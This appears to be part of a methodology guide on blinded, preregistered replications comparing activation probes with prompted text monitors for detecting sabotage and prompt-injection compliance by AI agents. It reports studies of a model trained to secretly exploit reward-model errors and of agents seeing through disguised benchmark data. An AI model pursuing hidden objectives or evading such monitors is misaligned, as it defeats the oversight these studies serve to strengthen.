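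Someone who cannot see the condition may still know what result the study predicts. Kwon labelled 50 compressed notes by hand to check the judge and kept the judge's verdicts in a separate file. Kwon calls this "blind to condition, not blind to hypothesis", because the only rater was also the paper's author. Kwon and the judge disagreed on 1 of 26 notes in the labelled-field condition and on 6 of 24 in the bracketed one. In five of the seven disagreements, Kwon had marked a claim as absent although its content was there. Most of those notes were dense lists, in which a short entry is easy to miss. Blinding cannot prevent this kind of uneven error, because the condition changes the material itself. A second rater with no stake in the result would help measure it.

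The material being scored can also reveal the condition to the scorer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect a rules file, prepared 687 messages for scoring under random keys, but 21 of them mentioned the rules file, so it marked those as not blind. A replication can mark such items too and report the probe's advantage with and without them.

### Monitors named A and B

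Some decisions require seeing the scores. For example, a team looking for labelling errors may want to read the transcripts on which the two monitors disagree most. A program can randomly name the monitors A and B, remove model names and written explanations, and show the scores under the new names. The team records its decisions before the program reveals which monitor is which.

Labeling the monitors A and B hides whether the probe or the language model is ahead, but not the size of the lead. If A leads by 12 points, a team that expects the probe to win will guess that A is the probe. One slip also reveals which monitor is which for the whole test. A probe cannot refuse to give a score, so any list that contains refusals must come from the language model. The team should therefore decide how to count refusals before the test, using development episodes kept out of the confirmatory test.

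### A custodian for the test labels

A custodian is a person or program that holds the labels, or the key to the blinding, and releases them only after the team has fixed its analysis. In a monitor test, the labels of the test episodes go directly to the custodian. The team receives the transcripts, runs both monitors, and submits the scores with the analysis code. The custodian checks that every planned run has been submitted, then executes the code once. The team can still set thresholds and debug its code on the development episodes, whose labels are open.

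The custodian can be a simple program. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a program encrypts the held-out labels when it creates them, and decrypts them after the researchers have chosen a threshold on separate data and frozen it. The paper presents this as a safeguard against the analyst's own temptation to look. A determined analyst could defeat it, but that may be an acceptable limit. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) describes a blinding scheme for an experiment called MUSE. The scheme deliberately does not defend against malicious colleagues, who could do damage in many other ways. It is meant to prevent accidents, so an analyst should not be able to reveal the result by deleting one line of code.

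Clinical trials are a stricter model for blinding. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an independent statistician assigned participants to work with or without a language model. The only study staff who knew the assignments were two coordinators, who collected the samples but did not help design the study, assess outcomes or analyze the data. The researchers wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group.

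A custodian who withholds outcomes until the last run finishes also removes the temptation to stop early. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) planned to withhold all outcomes until sixty training runs had finished, but its software evaluated each run as it ended. The team had therefore seen outcomes before correcting a denominator in its records from 1,224 to 2,448. The correction may well be right, and the paper reports no change to the protocol in response to the outcomes, but readers have to take that on trust.

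### Scrambling the advantage until the code is final

Analysis blinding goes further by giving the analyst a complete dataset from which someone has removed the key effect. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of such methods in a *Nature* essay that Stanford News (2015) reported on. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that analysis blinding takes at least two parties, a data manager who alters the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. A computer program usually alters the data, according to a passage that Christensen quotes from the *Nature* essay.

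Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, who work at the universities of Amsterdam and Utrecht, show how this would have worked in a large replication project, Holzmeister et al. (2025), in which they had taken part. The project repeated 26 online experiments from social science, following plans registered in advance. They ran six of the replications, and five initially failed. In three of those cases, the original authors raised problems after they had seen the result:

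- In one, they found a coding error in their own original analysis. Correcting it turned the failed replication into a successful one.
- In another, the replicators had collected the data twice because of a misunderstanding and used only the second batch. Only 11% of those participants answered every comprehension question correctly, compared with 17% in the first batch and 29% in the original study.
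- In the third, the replicators had to write their own code to prepare the data, and it contained serious mistakes. The two sides also disagreed about whom to exclude. The original authors' rules removed nearly half the participants, but the result was not significant under either set of rules.

The objections may all have been reasonable, but by then both sides knew which answer would help them. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen therefore propose another round of comments after data collection but before either side knows the result. The data manager shuffles only the outcome variable, for example each participant's choice to steal or not. If each participant experienced every condition, the manager shuffles the outcomes within each participant. The original authors can then check the code, the comprehension scores and the exclusions without knowing whether the effect is there. Once both sides agree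 on the analysis, they run it on the real data.

In a probe test, each episode receives a score from both monitors, so the equivalent is to swap the monitors' names at random within each seed. The procedure has five steps:

1. The custodian applies each monitor's threshold, set on development episodes, so that every score becomes an alarm or no alarm.
2. For each episode, a program flips a coin. On heads, it exchanges the names "probe" and "text" for the whole episode. On tails, it leaves them as they are.
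3. The analyst receives the swapped file and finishes the code, including the exclusions and the treatment of missing values. Supporters of the probe and of the text monitor can examine the same file and object.
4. The team freezes the code.
5. The custodian supplies the real names, and the code runs once.

The table applies one such swap to the earlier invented example of 200 bad cases, treated here as the bad episodes of one seed.

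| | Real names | After one random swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors raise an alarm | 120 | 120 |
| Only "probe" raises an alarm | 25 | 18 |
| Only "text" raises an alarm | 15 | 22 |
| Neither raises an alarm | 40 | 40 |
| Average recall of the two | 70% | 70% |
| Advantage of "probe" | +5 points | −2 points |

The swap preserves the transcripts, the labels, the number of episodes in each seed, the average recall and the 40 episodes on which the monitors disagree. Because it moves whole episodes, it also preserves the correlation between steps. It hides which monitor was right in those 40 episodes, so the advantage in the swapped file is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √40/200, or 3.2 points. The analyst still learns that the real advantage lies between −20 and +20 points, since its size cannot exceed 40/200.

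Shuffling the bad and good labels across episodes would also remove the advantage, but it would make both monitors look useless, so the analyst could not notice if their average recall was suspiciously low. Swapping the monitors' names for a whole seed at once is simpler, but the analyst can still see the size of each seed's advantage, just not which monitor has it.

The custodian has to keep the swap's random seed private, because an analyst could use it to undo the swap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) recovered all 64 answer keys for a set of test questions in a similar way, by using the same seed to rerun the program that had built the set.

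Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen worked out their blinding after the project had ended, so they show that it was feasible, but not that it would have prevented the disputes. The reviewer Rachel Heyard makes this point in Collabra: Psychology's *Peer Review and Communication History* for the paper. Adam Morris, one of the original authors, adds that blinding would not have settled his main disagreement, about whether participants from that online platform were still reliable, which he had raised before the replicators collected any data. Blinding would not settle a dispute about whether an agent benchmark resembles real deployment either.

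*Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) makes the more general objection that hiding outcomes is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent bias. An analyst who cannot see the outcomes can still see other chance differences between the groups and choose adjustments that exploit them. In a monitor test, an analyst who knows that the probe does badly on long episodes could propose excluding them without seeing any scores. The paper also describes a way to partition the data that avoids the bias while leaving the outcomes visible. The objection is a good reason not to let blinding replace the frozen protocol, which limits the choices left open. Blinding makes it harder to base those remaining choices on the result.

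### Blinding investigators to a hidden objective

Investigators can also be blinded to what a model is hiding. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind auditing game at Anthropic. One group trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned from invented documents that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model.

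| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features. But Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data by meaning, with a small separate model and the same query, would have led to the same documents. The third team succeeded without using the model's internals.

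The game tests whether auditors can discover an unknown objective. It cannot measure a probe's advantage, because no probe scored the same items as a text monitor. The teams also differed in size, background and access to data, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the game does not support firm conclusions about which technique works best.

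Blinding the people who build the two monitors to the test's hidden tasks would prevent them from tailoring the monitors to those tasks. A researcher who knows that the test agents disable firewalls can write a text-monitor prompt, or choose a question to append for the probe, that is tailored to catching that behavior. Marks and colleagues, who also studied eight techniques without blinding, similarly caution that a blind investigator might not have thought of the queries that worked.

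### What a file hash proves about timing

Readers need evidence that a team fixed its protocol before seeing the results. Many teams provide it by publishing a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so if a team publishes the hash first and the protocol later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the protocol has not changed.

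A hash contains no date. Serval (2026) notes this limit in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, for a study with eleven hashed documents. The evidence about timing comes from the code repository's history, where the author's own computer sets the dates. That history shows that Serval recorded the criterion for the first test at 17:40 on 12 August, after results from three seeds had suggested it, and hashed it at 21:47, after reading the results table. The hash would have been equally valid at either time. Serval discloses this sequence and does not call the test preregistered.

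A hash also cannot show who looked at results early. Two of Serval's later experiments shared a protocol hashed before either began. One finished first, and its results were read three times, when the other had completed 1, 5 and 10 of its 20 pairs of runs. The author's AI coding assistant did the first reading, at the author's request. Serval reports that nobody read the unfinished experiment's results early and that it ran to its planned size, but the hash does not verify either statement.

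An independent timestamp is better evidence. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* deposited its protocol and had an outside archive, Software Heritage, take snapshots. Such a record shows that a file existed by a certain date, but its authors could already have seen data by then, or could have deposited several protocols and later cited the most convenient one.

The biology trial's statistician took the seeds for random assignment from a public source of random numbers run by NIST, the US standards institute, and registered in advance which timestamps would supply them. This prevents anyone from trying several assignments and keeping a favourite. Swapping the monitor names requires a secret seed, because an analyst could use a public one to undo the swap. The custodian can publish the seed's hash beforehand to prove later that they did not change it. The seed should be long, because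 a computer can quickly hash every eight-digit number and find the match.

### What blinding costs and how it fails

Blinding can hide bugs as well as results. If a fault turns some of the text monitor's alarms into missing values, an analyst working with swapped monitor names sees the gaps but not that they all come from one monitor. Checking each monitor without blinding on development episodes will catch many such faults.

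For the rest, the team can agree to report results both with and without the correction. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which measures what a model's internal states add to error detection, had a flaw in one calculation that affected almost all records. Before opening the true labels, the researchers specified the original calculation, the alternatives and how to interpret them. One alternative left the gain in the affected setting at 0.0028, still a few thousandths, so the flaw did not change the conclusion. Serval's hashed plan mistakenly treated paired runs as independent, so Serval also reported both results, giving the planned *p*-value alongside the correct one.

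Blinding also adds work. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which hides names from a language model that analyses data, identifies this work as the main barrier to adoption and packages the procedure as an add-on for a coding assistant. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen believe that blinding saves more time in disputes than it takes, but nobody has measured this for replications of probe results. A program can do most of a custodian's work, so the delay in a monitor test would probably come mainly from waiting for every run to finish.

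Blinding can also fail without anyone noticing. *JockeyBench* (2026), a horse-racing forecasting benchmark, disguised the data fields it gave to AI agents. Claude Opus 5 recognised the field for past finishing positions because its values formed a complete ranking within each race. GPT-6 Astra used the spacing of the integers to work out how the numbers had been rescaled. Monitor scores are just as easy to recognise, because the text monitor's scores tie far more often than the probe's, and rescaling preserves those ties. Converting scores to alarms before the swap removes this clue, but the analyst must then use development data to study tied top scores.

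Files can also reveal the result. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) withheld all figures from an AI reviewer's prompt, but the prompt listed two files that contained them. The paper concluded that the reviewer's agreement with an earlier review established nothing. Coding assistants now often fix bugs and run analyses, so the custodian has to keep the key where they cannot read it.

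Before it restores the monitors' names, a team can test its blinding by asking the analyst to guess which score came from the probe in each of ten sampled episodes. An analyst guessing at random would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. If the analyst does that well, the team should report the analysis as unblinded.

Small teams can hide scores from labellers and withhold all results until the last run has finished with little effort. These two measures protect the decisions that an interim result can most easily bias. Analysis blinding takes more preparation. It is most useful when the agents write new transcripts, because those are likely to raise questions about exclusions and missing scores that the protocol does not cover.

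## Running the replication step by step

Researchers have used every part of the full design somewhere, but no published test of a safety monitor appears to combine them all. The most complete frozen protocol comes from legal text classification. Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, wrote it to test, on eighteen new seeds, whether their method of spotting conflicts between Chinese national laws and local rules beat a standard classifier. A team that wants to retest a probe's advantage can borrow much of it and add the parts that a comparison of monitors needs. In order, the team should:

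1. State one claim and one metric.
2. Set the smallest advantage of interest.
3. Fix the recipe for the probe and for a text monitor that has had equal tuning.
4. Reserve separate episodes for setting thresholds.
5. List the new seeds, with backups.
6. Define void runs, meaning runs that do not count.
7. Choose the decision rule, then date and publish the protocol.
8. Train the models, run the agents and score the episodes, while a custodian holds the labels.
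9. Finish the analysis code on blinded data.
10. Release the labels, run the code once and report the verdict.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

A hypothetical team has trained a coding agent to sabotage some of its tasks. After some searching, the team found a linear probe that beat a prompted text monitor by 0.08 AUROC on that one model. The claim "probes detect sabotage better" is too vague to retest, because almost any result could count for or against it. The team can instead retest the narrower claim that the probe's AUROC for telling sabotaged episodes from honest ones exceeds the named text monitor's by at least 0.05 on a stated set of new tasks, averaged over new training runs of the same recipe.

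Only one metric should decide the verdict, but the team can report others if it labels them in advance. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which tests neural networks that model fluids, distinguishes between results that decide the verdict, results that have their own rule but don't affect the verdict, and results that had to be reported but had no rule. It marks as post hoc every analysis chosen after the results were known.

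The metric should match the intended use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction it has just read in a tool result. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent complied. A team that plans to halt agents on an alarm should therefore measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

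The figure of 0.05 should come from how much work the probe would take. For example, the team might have to refit it after every model update and think that worthwhile only for a gain of at least 0.05. Supporters of the original claim should agree to the figure before the test. *Replication Studies*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, describes a psychology replication that worked this way. The original researchers declared any effect of 50 milliseconds or less negligible, and the replication was large enough to rule out bigger effects.

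Without such a figure, a large test can confirm an advantage too small to be useful. Lakens describes another replication that found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.12. The whole interval is above zero, but the original study had reported an effect of 3.01.

### What each seed may change

A new model seed produces new weights and activations, so some parts of the experiment have to change with it. The protocol should list those parts, because after a disappointing run the team could adjust anything the protocol doesn't specify.

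| Part | Fixed for every seed | Redone for each model seed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored model | Training data, recipe, number of steps | Weights |
| Episodes | Tasks, prompts, sampling settings | The agent's transcripts |
| Probe | Layer, pooling rule, penalty, appended question | Weights and constant |
| Prompted text monitor | Model version, prompt, score format | Nothing |
| Trained text classifier | Architecture, training recipe | Weights |
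| Threshold | Target false-positive rate, method | The threshold itself |
| Labels | Rubric, labelling model or people | Labels of the new transcripts |

The best layer may differ between models, so the team can freeze a selection rule instead of a layer, for example "of these six layers, use the one with the highest AUROC on the validation episodes". The test then measures how well the whole recipe works, including the rule. Choosing the layer by its test AUROC would bring back the selection that the replication is meant to remove.

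The protocol should record how many versions of each monitor the team tried, so readers can check that the tuning was equal. The team should train a text classifier on the same labelled transcripts as the probe. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* includes such a classifier, which catches fewer leaks than the probe when both flag the same share of calls.

The protocol should also name a single text monitor for the main comparison and have it score every episode. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran several monitors, but one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only the SHADE-Arena episodes from two of the three largest agents. That is reasonable for a broad survey, but in a confirmatory test it would leave unclear which monitor the probe has to beat.

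The scoring code needs testing before the team freezes it. For *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting sources, the researchers recorded the system, baselines, data, scoring code and hypotheses with their hashes, then ran the test once. Their prediction failed on one dataset and held on the other. They later found that the rule for matching answers was too lenient, and they no longer use either result as evidence. Checking a few dozen development examples by hand might have exposed the flaw before they used up a locked test set.

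A team can freeze the protocol late, as long as no confirmatory result exists yet. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) committed one decision rule at 11:34 and had its first result at 11:35, because the code was already written. It kept the record in its own repository, whereas Liu and Tan registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry that assigns its own timestamps.

### How many harmless episodes a threshold needs

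To check a claim about recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the team should set the threshold on calibration episodes that it does not use for fitting or testing.

Gao gives the minimum number of harmless episodes. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless episodes and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if none of the *m* scores fell in the top α of the distribution, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^*m*. To keep this probability at or below δ, the team needs

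*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 0.05, the team needs at least 59 harmless episodes to claim with 95% confidence that the threshold meets its target false-positive rate. A 1% target requires 299. One of Gao's four settings had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% target, which requires 29. Gao's procedure set no threshold there and did not count the zero false alarms as a success.

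These numbers depend on the calibration and test episodes coming from the same distribution. In the test with malicious instructions, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-positive rate gave 18.7% and 20.0%. The protocol should therefore require the team to report each monitor's actual false-positive rate on the test. If the probe's was 19% and the text monitor's was 10%, comparing their recall would unfairly favor the probe.

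It also matters whether the false-positive rate is measured per step or per episode. At a 5% rate per step, an episode with ten independent steps has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. If an alarm halts the agent, the threshold has to be set for whole episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents* reports that with a per-episode threshold, its probe catches only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak, far fewer than with a per-call threshold.

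### Seeds, backups and void runs

Liu and Tan used a short program to derive eighteen seeds and twelve backups from the hash of an earlier registration, skipping every seed they had already used. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same list, which rules out running forty seeds and reporting the best eighteen.

They also wrote down what would happen if a run failed. If the machine ran out of memory or disconnected, the program would retry the same seed up to twice. If the training itself failed, the program would move to the next backup seed. It made these decisions without human judgement, and a filter removed all performance figures from the logs that the operator could see. Every run on the main model finished without a retry or a backup seed.

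If three of ten training runs collapse and the team replaces them, the average describes only runs that don't collapse. This is acceptable if the claim covers only usable models, but the team should report how many runs it replaced.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) define a void run more strictly in *Where Reliability Lives*, which reports experiments on a simulated settlement of software agents. They void a run if a fault in the apparatus makes it uninterpretable, and they never count a void run as a result about the agents. They voided five runs because they could not establish which language model had produced them, then replaced them under a stricter check. A monitor test could have the same problem if a provider changed the model behind the text monitor halfway through.

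The invented team could reasonably void a run if it crashes and cannot be recovered, if a hash does not match the frozen code or data, or if the text monitor's version changes. A low AUROC, a refusal by the text monitor or an unusual style of sabotage would not justify voiding a run. A void rule that depends on either monitor's scores can by itself give one monitor an advantage.

A model that almost never sabotages its task is a harder case, because calculating the AUROC requires examples of sabotage. The protocol should set a minimum number of these examples. Gao had required 40 positive cases for the test with malicious instructions, got 38, and labelled the result as having insufficient support instead of lowering the minimum.

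The protocol should also forbid adding seeds after the verdict. After narrowly failing an earlier test with nine seeds, Liu and Tan changed the method and registered a new test with eighteen fresh seeds rather than adding more to the old one. They committed to abandoning the method as their main contribution if it failed again. Readers should still count both attempts. If each test has a 2.5% chance of passing without any real advantage, the chance that at least one of the two passes is about 5%.

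### Opening the test set once

The team then trains the models, runs the agents and saves both monitors' scores, under whatever blinding it has chosen. Software can enforce part of the protocol. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, the data-loading program opened a test set only if the frozen evaluation script was running and the registered plan was present and unmodified. The researchers also published the hash of every trained model before opening the data, so they could not swap in a better one afterwards.

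Frozen results also need protection from accidents. For *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, the researchers once launched a retest with an output folder that would have added new results to their frozen files. They confirmed afterwards that the files had not changed. Making such files read-only would prevent this.

The analysis should first reduce each model seed to one number, the probe's advantage on that seed's episodes, and then apply the decision rule to the list of these numbers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, similarly averages over checkpoints within each seed before comparing conditions.

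### Every seed positive, or an interval on the mean

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) froze a rule that requires every seed to agree. They studied systems that turn questions into database queries and decline to answer when unsure. The threshold for declining depends on example answers labelled right or wrong. Lenient labels come from running each query on one database, where a wrong query can return the right table by luck. Stricter labels come from running each query on many databases.

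The researchers measured how much the lenient labels understate the systems' error rate. Under the frozen rule, a model showed an understatement if, with both ways of splitting the data, the gap was above zero on each of three seeds and averaged at least 1 percentage point. All four models met these criteria, with average gaps between 2.73 and 10.23 points.

In that study, the sign condition was almost certain to be met. Any answer accepted under the strict labels is also accepted under the lenient ones, so the gap could not be negative. A probe's advantage can be positive or negative, so the same condition would be much harder to meet. The seeds also changed only the sampling of queries from four fixed models, and results would probably have varied more if the researchers had retrained the models.

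The study also tested whether using the strict databases throughout would lower the error rate by at least 3 points. For one model, the error rate fell with every seed, as predicted, but the average reduction was 2.90 points for one way of splitting the data and 1.26 for the other, so the researchers recorded a failure. They had also named the possible overall outcomes in advance, including a mixed result.

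Marsden and colleagues compare seeds in pairs and report the direction and size of each change. In one experiment, a tribunal in their simulated settlement decides who caused mine collapses. One change to its evidence rules cut false accusations from 44 to 4 out of 107 verdicts. On the ten fresh seeds, false accusations fell in five and stayed the same in five. The change would have failed a test that required every seed to improve, even though it removed most of the false accusations and made no seed worse.

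They deliberately report no significance tests. The simulation gives the same result whenever it runs with the same seed, and they ran every seed on a list fixed in advance, so they make no claim about other seeds. The invented team does make a claim about other seeds, because it wants to know about models it has not yet trained, so it should report the same seed-by-seed changes and add an interval.

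The usual interval for the mean is

mean ± *t* × SD/√*S*,

where SD is the standard deviation of the *S* seed-level advantages and *t* comes from Student's distribution with *S* − 1 degrees of freedom. Liu and Tan combined such an interval with a minimum mean. Their method had to beat the baseline by at least 0.8 points on average, with the lower limits of two kinds of 95% interval above zero. On the main model, the mean was 0.916 points and the *t*-interval ran from 0.448 to 1.384, so the method passed.

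Two of those eighteen seeds were slightly negative, so the method would have failed a rule requiring every seed to be positive. This was to be expected, because a normal distribution with a mean of 0.916 and a standard deviation of 0.941 gives each seed about an 83% chance of being positive, and all eighteen about a 4% chance.

The table compares the two rules for a probe that has no true advantage and for one that beats the text monitor on 90% of training runs. The advantages are assumed to follow a normal distribution, and a probe passes the interval rule if the whole 95% interval is above zero.

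| Seeds | All positive, no advantage | All positive, real advantage | Interval above zero, no advantage | Interval above zero, real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 2.5% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 18 | under 0.001% | 15% | 2.5% | over 99% |

The all-positive rule is lenient with three seeds, passing a worthless probe one time in eight. With five seeds, it performs about as well as the interval rule. Beyond five, each added seed makes a good probe less likely to pass the all-positive rule and more likely to pass the interval rule.

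The all-positive rule does suit a claim about reliability, such as "the probe wins on at least 95% of training runs". But three wins out of three support it only weakly, because a probe that wins on only 37% of runs would still win all three about 5% of the time. To support the claim, the team would need 59 wins in a row, by the same arithmetic as for thresholds.

The team should publish every seed's result beside the interval on the mean, because the interval can hide an outlier. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) includes a five-seed study in which one seed accounted for 95.7% of one method's total error, so that method's average error mostly reflects a single run.

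### What a handful of seeds can show

If the signs were coin flips, the probability that all *S* advantages are positive would be 2^(−*S*), which is 0.125 for three seeds, 0.063 for four and 0.031 for five. These one-sided figures apply if the team predicted the direction in advance. A two-sided test doubles them.

An exact version of this argument also uses the sizes of the advantages. The program flips the signs of the seed-level advantages in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) used eight seeds. If all eight differences have the same sign, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five seeds, the smallest possible value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a team that requires a two-sided *p* below 0.05 from this test cannot pass, however large the advantage.

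The sign-flip test assumes that, if the probe has no true advantage, a difference of +0.03 is as likely as one of −0.03. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that equal averages do not guarantee this symmetry. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the simpler sign test when the symmetry is doubtful. The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so it needs more seeds to detect the same advantage.

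Comparing separate groups of runs is harder still. Zhou and Tao report a *p*-value of 0.1 for a behaviour that appears in all three runs of one recipe and none of the three runs of another. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs show the behaviour, and two of them separate the recipes completely, one in each direction, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 2/20. With four runs per recipe, complete separation would give 2/70, or about 0.03.

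Three seeds can still be informative. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a model from three seeds each, and the worst run of one version beat the best run of the other on all four reported measures. A test that ignores the size of the differences gives a p-value of 0.1 here too. But on the main measure, the two versions differed by 0.042 to 0.050, while the original seed differed from the average of the two later ones by at most 0.0015. A difference so much larger than the spread between seeds is strong evidence, if three runs are enough to reveal the true spread.

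### An invented example, from six seeds to a verdict

In exploratory work, the hypothetical team found that its probe beat the text monitor by 0.08 AUROC. The team retests this advantage on six new model seeds and gets +0.06, +0.01, −0.02, +0.05, +0.03 and 0.00.

The six values add up to 0.13, so the mean is 0.022. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.00468. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.031, and dividing that by √6 gives a standard error of 0.0125. For six seeds, the critical *t* value is 2.57, so the 95% interval is 0.022 ± 0.032, or about −0.010 to 0.054.

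The protocol had set the smallest advantage of interest at 0.05 and listed four possible verdicts. The last column shows which mean values would have produced each verdict with the same spread.

| Verdict | Condition | Mean of the six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Useful advantage confirmed | Whole interval above 0.05 | Above 0.082 |
| Useful advantage ruled out | Whole interval below 0.05 | Below 0.018 |
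| Inconclusive | Interval contains 0.05 | 0.018 to 0.082 |
| Undefined | Too few valid runs, even after backups | None |

The interval contains 0.05, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a useful advantage. It also contains zero, so the test has not shown that the probe is better at all. With this spread, showing any advantage would have required a mean above 0.032.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) used the same four kinds of verdict in a study of the geometry of a language model's activations. The main prediction was that a measure of curvature would be higher for certain directions. The interval fell entirely below both the preset threshold and zero, so Richards reported the prediction as falsified. Richards reported another comparison as undefined because too few cases could be matched on size.

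The invented team would have failed a rule like the one in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, which requires every seed to be above zero and the mean to be at least 0.05. Six seeds with this spread do not show that the probe has no useful advantage, though a reader could take "fail" to mean that.

The confidence level also changes the verdict. A 90% interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.047, entirely below 0.05, and would have ruled out a useful advantage. Lakens uses a 90% interval because ruling out large effects is a one-sided test with a 5% error rate. The guide for engineers uses 95% for claims that two methods perform about equally. The team can defend either level but has to choose one before it sees the six numbers.

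The new mean of 0.022 is well below 0.08, but this does not show that the exploratory result was a fluke. Lakens warns against treating an original estimate as exact, and the +0.08 came from one model. If single models vary with a standard deviation of 0.031, the difference between that model and the mean of the six new ones has a standard error of 0.033, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.14. This calculation also ignores the inflation from searching for the best probe.

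A rough estimate of the standard deviation from two or three exploratory models would have shown the team, before training started, that six seeds were too few. Even if the new seeds had averaged exactly 0.08, the lower limit would have been 0.048, just short of confirming a useful advantage. With a true advantage of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.03, a replication with six seeds would confirm a useful advantage only about half the time, and one with ten seeds about 80% of the time.

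The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of test tasks, because all six models faced the same ones. If that choice added a standard error of 0.01, the total would rise from 0.0125 to 0.016. In Liu and Tan's main result, resampling the seeds gave an interval from 0.51 to 1.35 points, but resampling the test examples with the seeds fixed gave a much wider one, from −0.41 to 2.25. The result passed their rule, which tested whether the method helps on average over training runs, but it is less certain for new legal texts.

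### If a tie would be good enough

A developer who would accept a slightly worse probe because it is cheaper needs to test for non-inferiority, with its own margin. If the invented team had declared beforehand that it would accept a loss of up to 0.02 AUROC, the same six seeds would have clearly shown non-inferiority, because the whole 95% interval is above −0.02.

An equivalence claim is stricter and requires the whole interval to lie between −*m* and +*m*, where *m* is the declared margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because small tests often miss real differences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited sixteen published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

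Singh also calculates how many test items an equivalence claim needs. What matters is how often the two systems disagree, not how hard the items are. If they disagree on a share *d* of the items and have the same true accuracy, then

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d*/*m*²

items give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence with a 90% interval. For example, if two monitors give different verdicts on 20% of bad episodes and the margin is 5 points of recall, the team needs 495 bad episodes. A margin of 2 points would need more than 3,000. The formula covers only the choice of items, so the team needs several model seeds as well if its claim covers new models.

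### When a full replication is worth its cost

Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, argue that researchers should weigh the resources a replication requires against the harm a wrong claim could do. They consider a large investment in accurate results worthwhile for a vaccine meant for billions of people, but they don't expect the same effort for every published finding. By this reasoning, a developer who plans to replace its text monitor with a probe should run a full replication, because misses could go unnoticed for months. A paper that compares pooling rules to suggest new ideas doesn't need one.

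The computing time depends mostly on how long the monitored models take to train. At the 20 hours per run that Zhou and Tao needed, ten models would occupy one A100 chip for more than eight days. Liu and Tan's classifiers were much smaller, and all 36 runs for their main test took 11.8 hours on one consumer graphics card. To save effort, they would repeat the test on a second base model only if the first test passed. The repeat took another 11.3 hours.

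Training only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed, takes less compute than training the whole model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained adapters with only the seed changed to measure how much scores vary with the seed. The paper describes this variation as larger than the error from the choice of test items, which was about ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 items. Retraining adapters on the same base model does not measure how a probe's advantage would vary with a different base model.

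A team that cannot retrain the monitored model can limit its claim to that model, write new tasks and redraw everything else. Most of the independent evidence then comes from the tasks, so the team should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole tasks.

Testing text monitors that run on another company's servers takes some extra care but little money. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes a suitable routine from its tests of Claude Opus 5. In two of its three studies, the researchers committed to secret seeds before sending any requests and revealed them afterwards. They attempted each request once, without automatic retries, and stored the raw responses so they could recompute every score offline. In a monitor test, the single-attempt rule would prevent the team from repeating a request until the text monitor gave a more convenient score.

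The smallest useful version keeps the existing model, probe and text monitor and applies them once to a few hundred new tasks. This removes the inflation caused by choosing a probe on the old test set, but it cannot show whether the probe's advantage would recur in another training run. If the advantage disappears at this stage, the team can skip training ten models.

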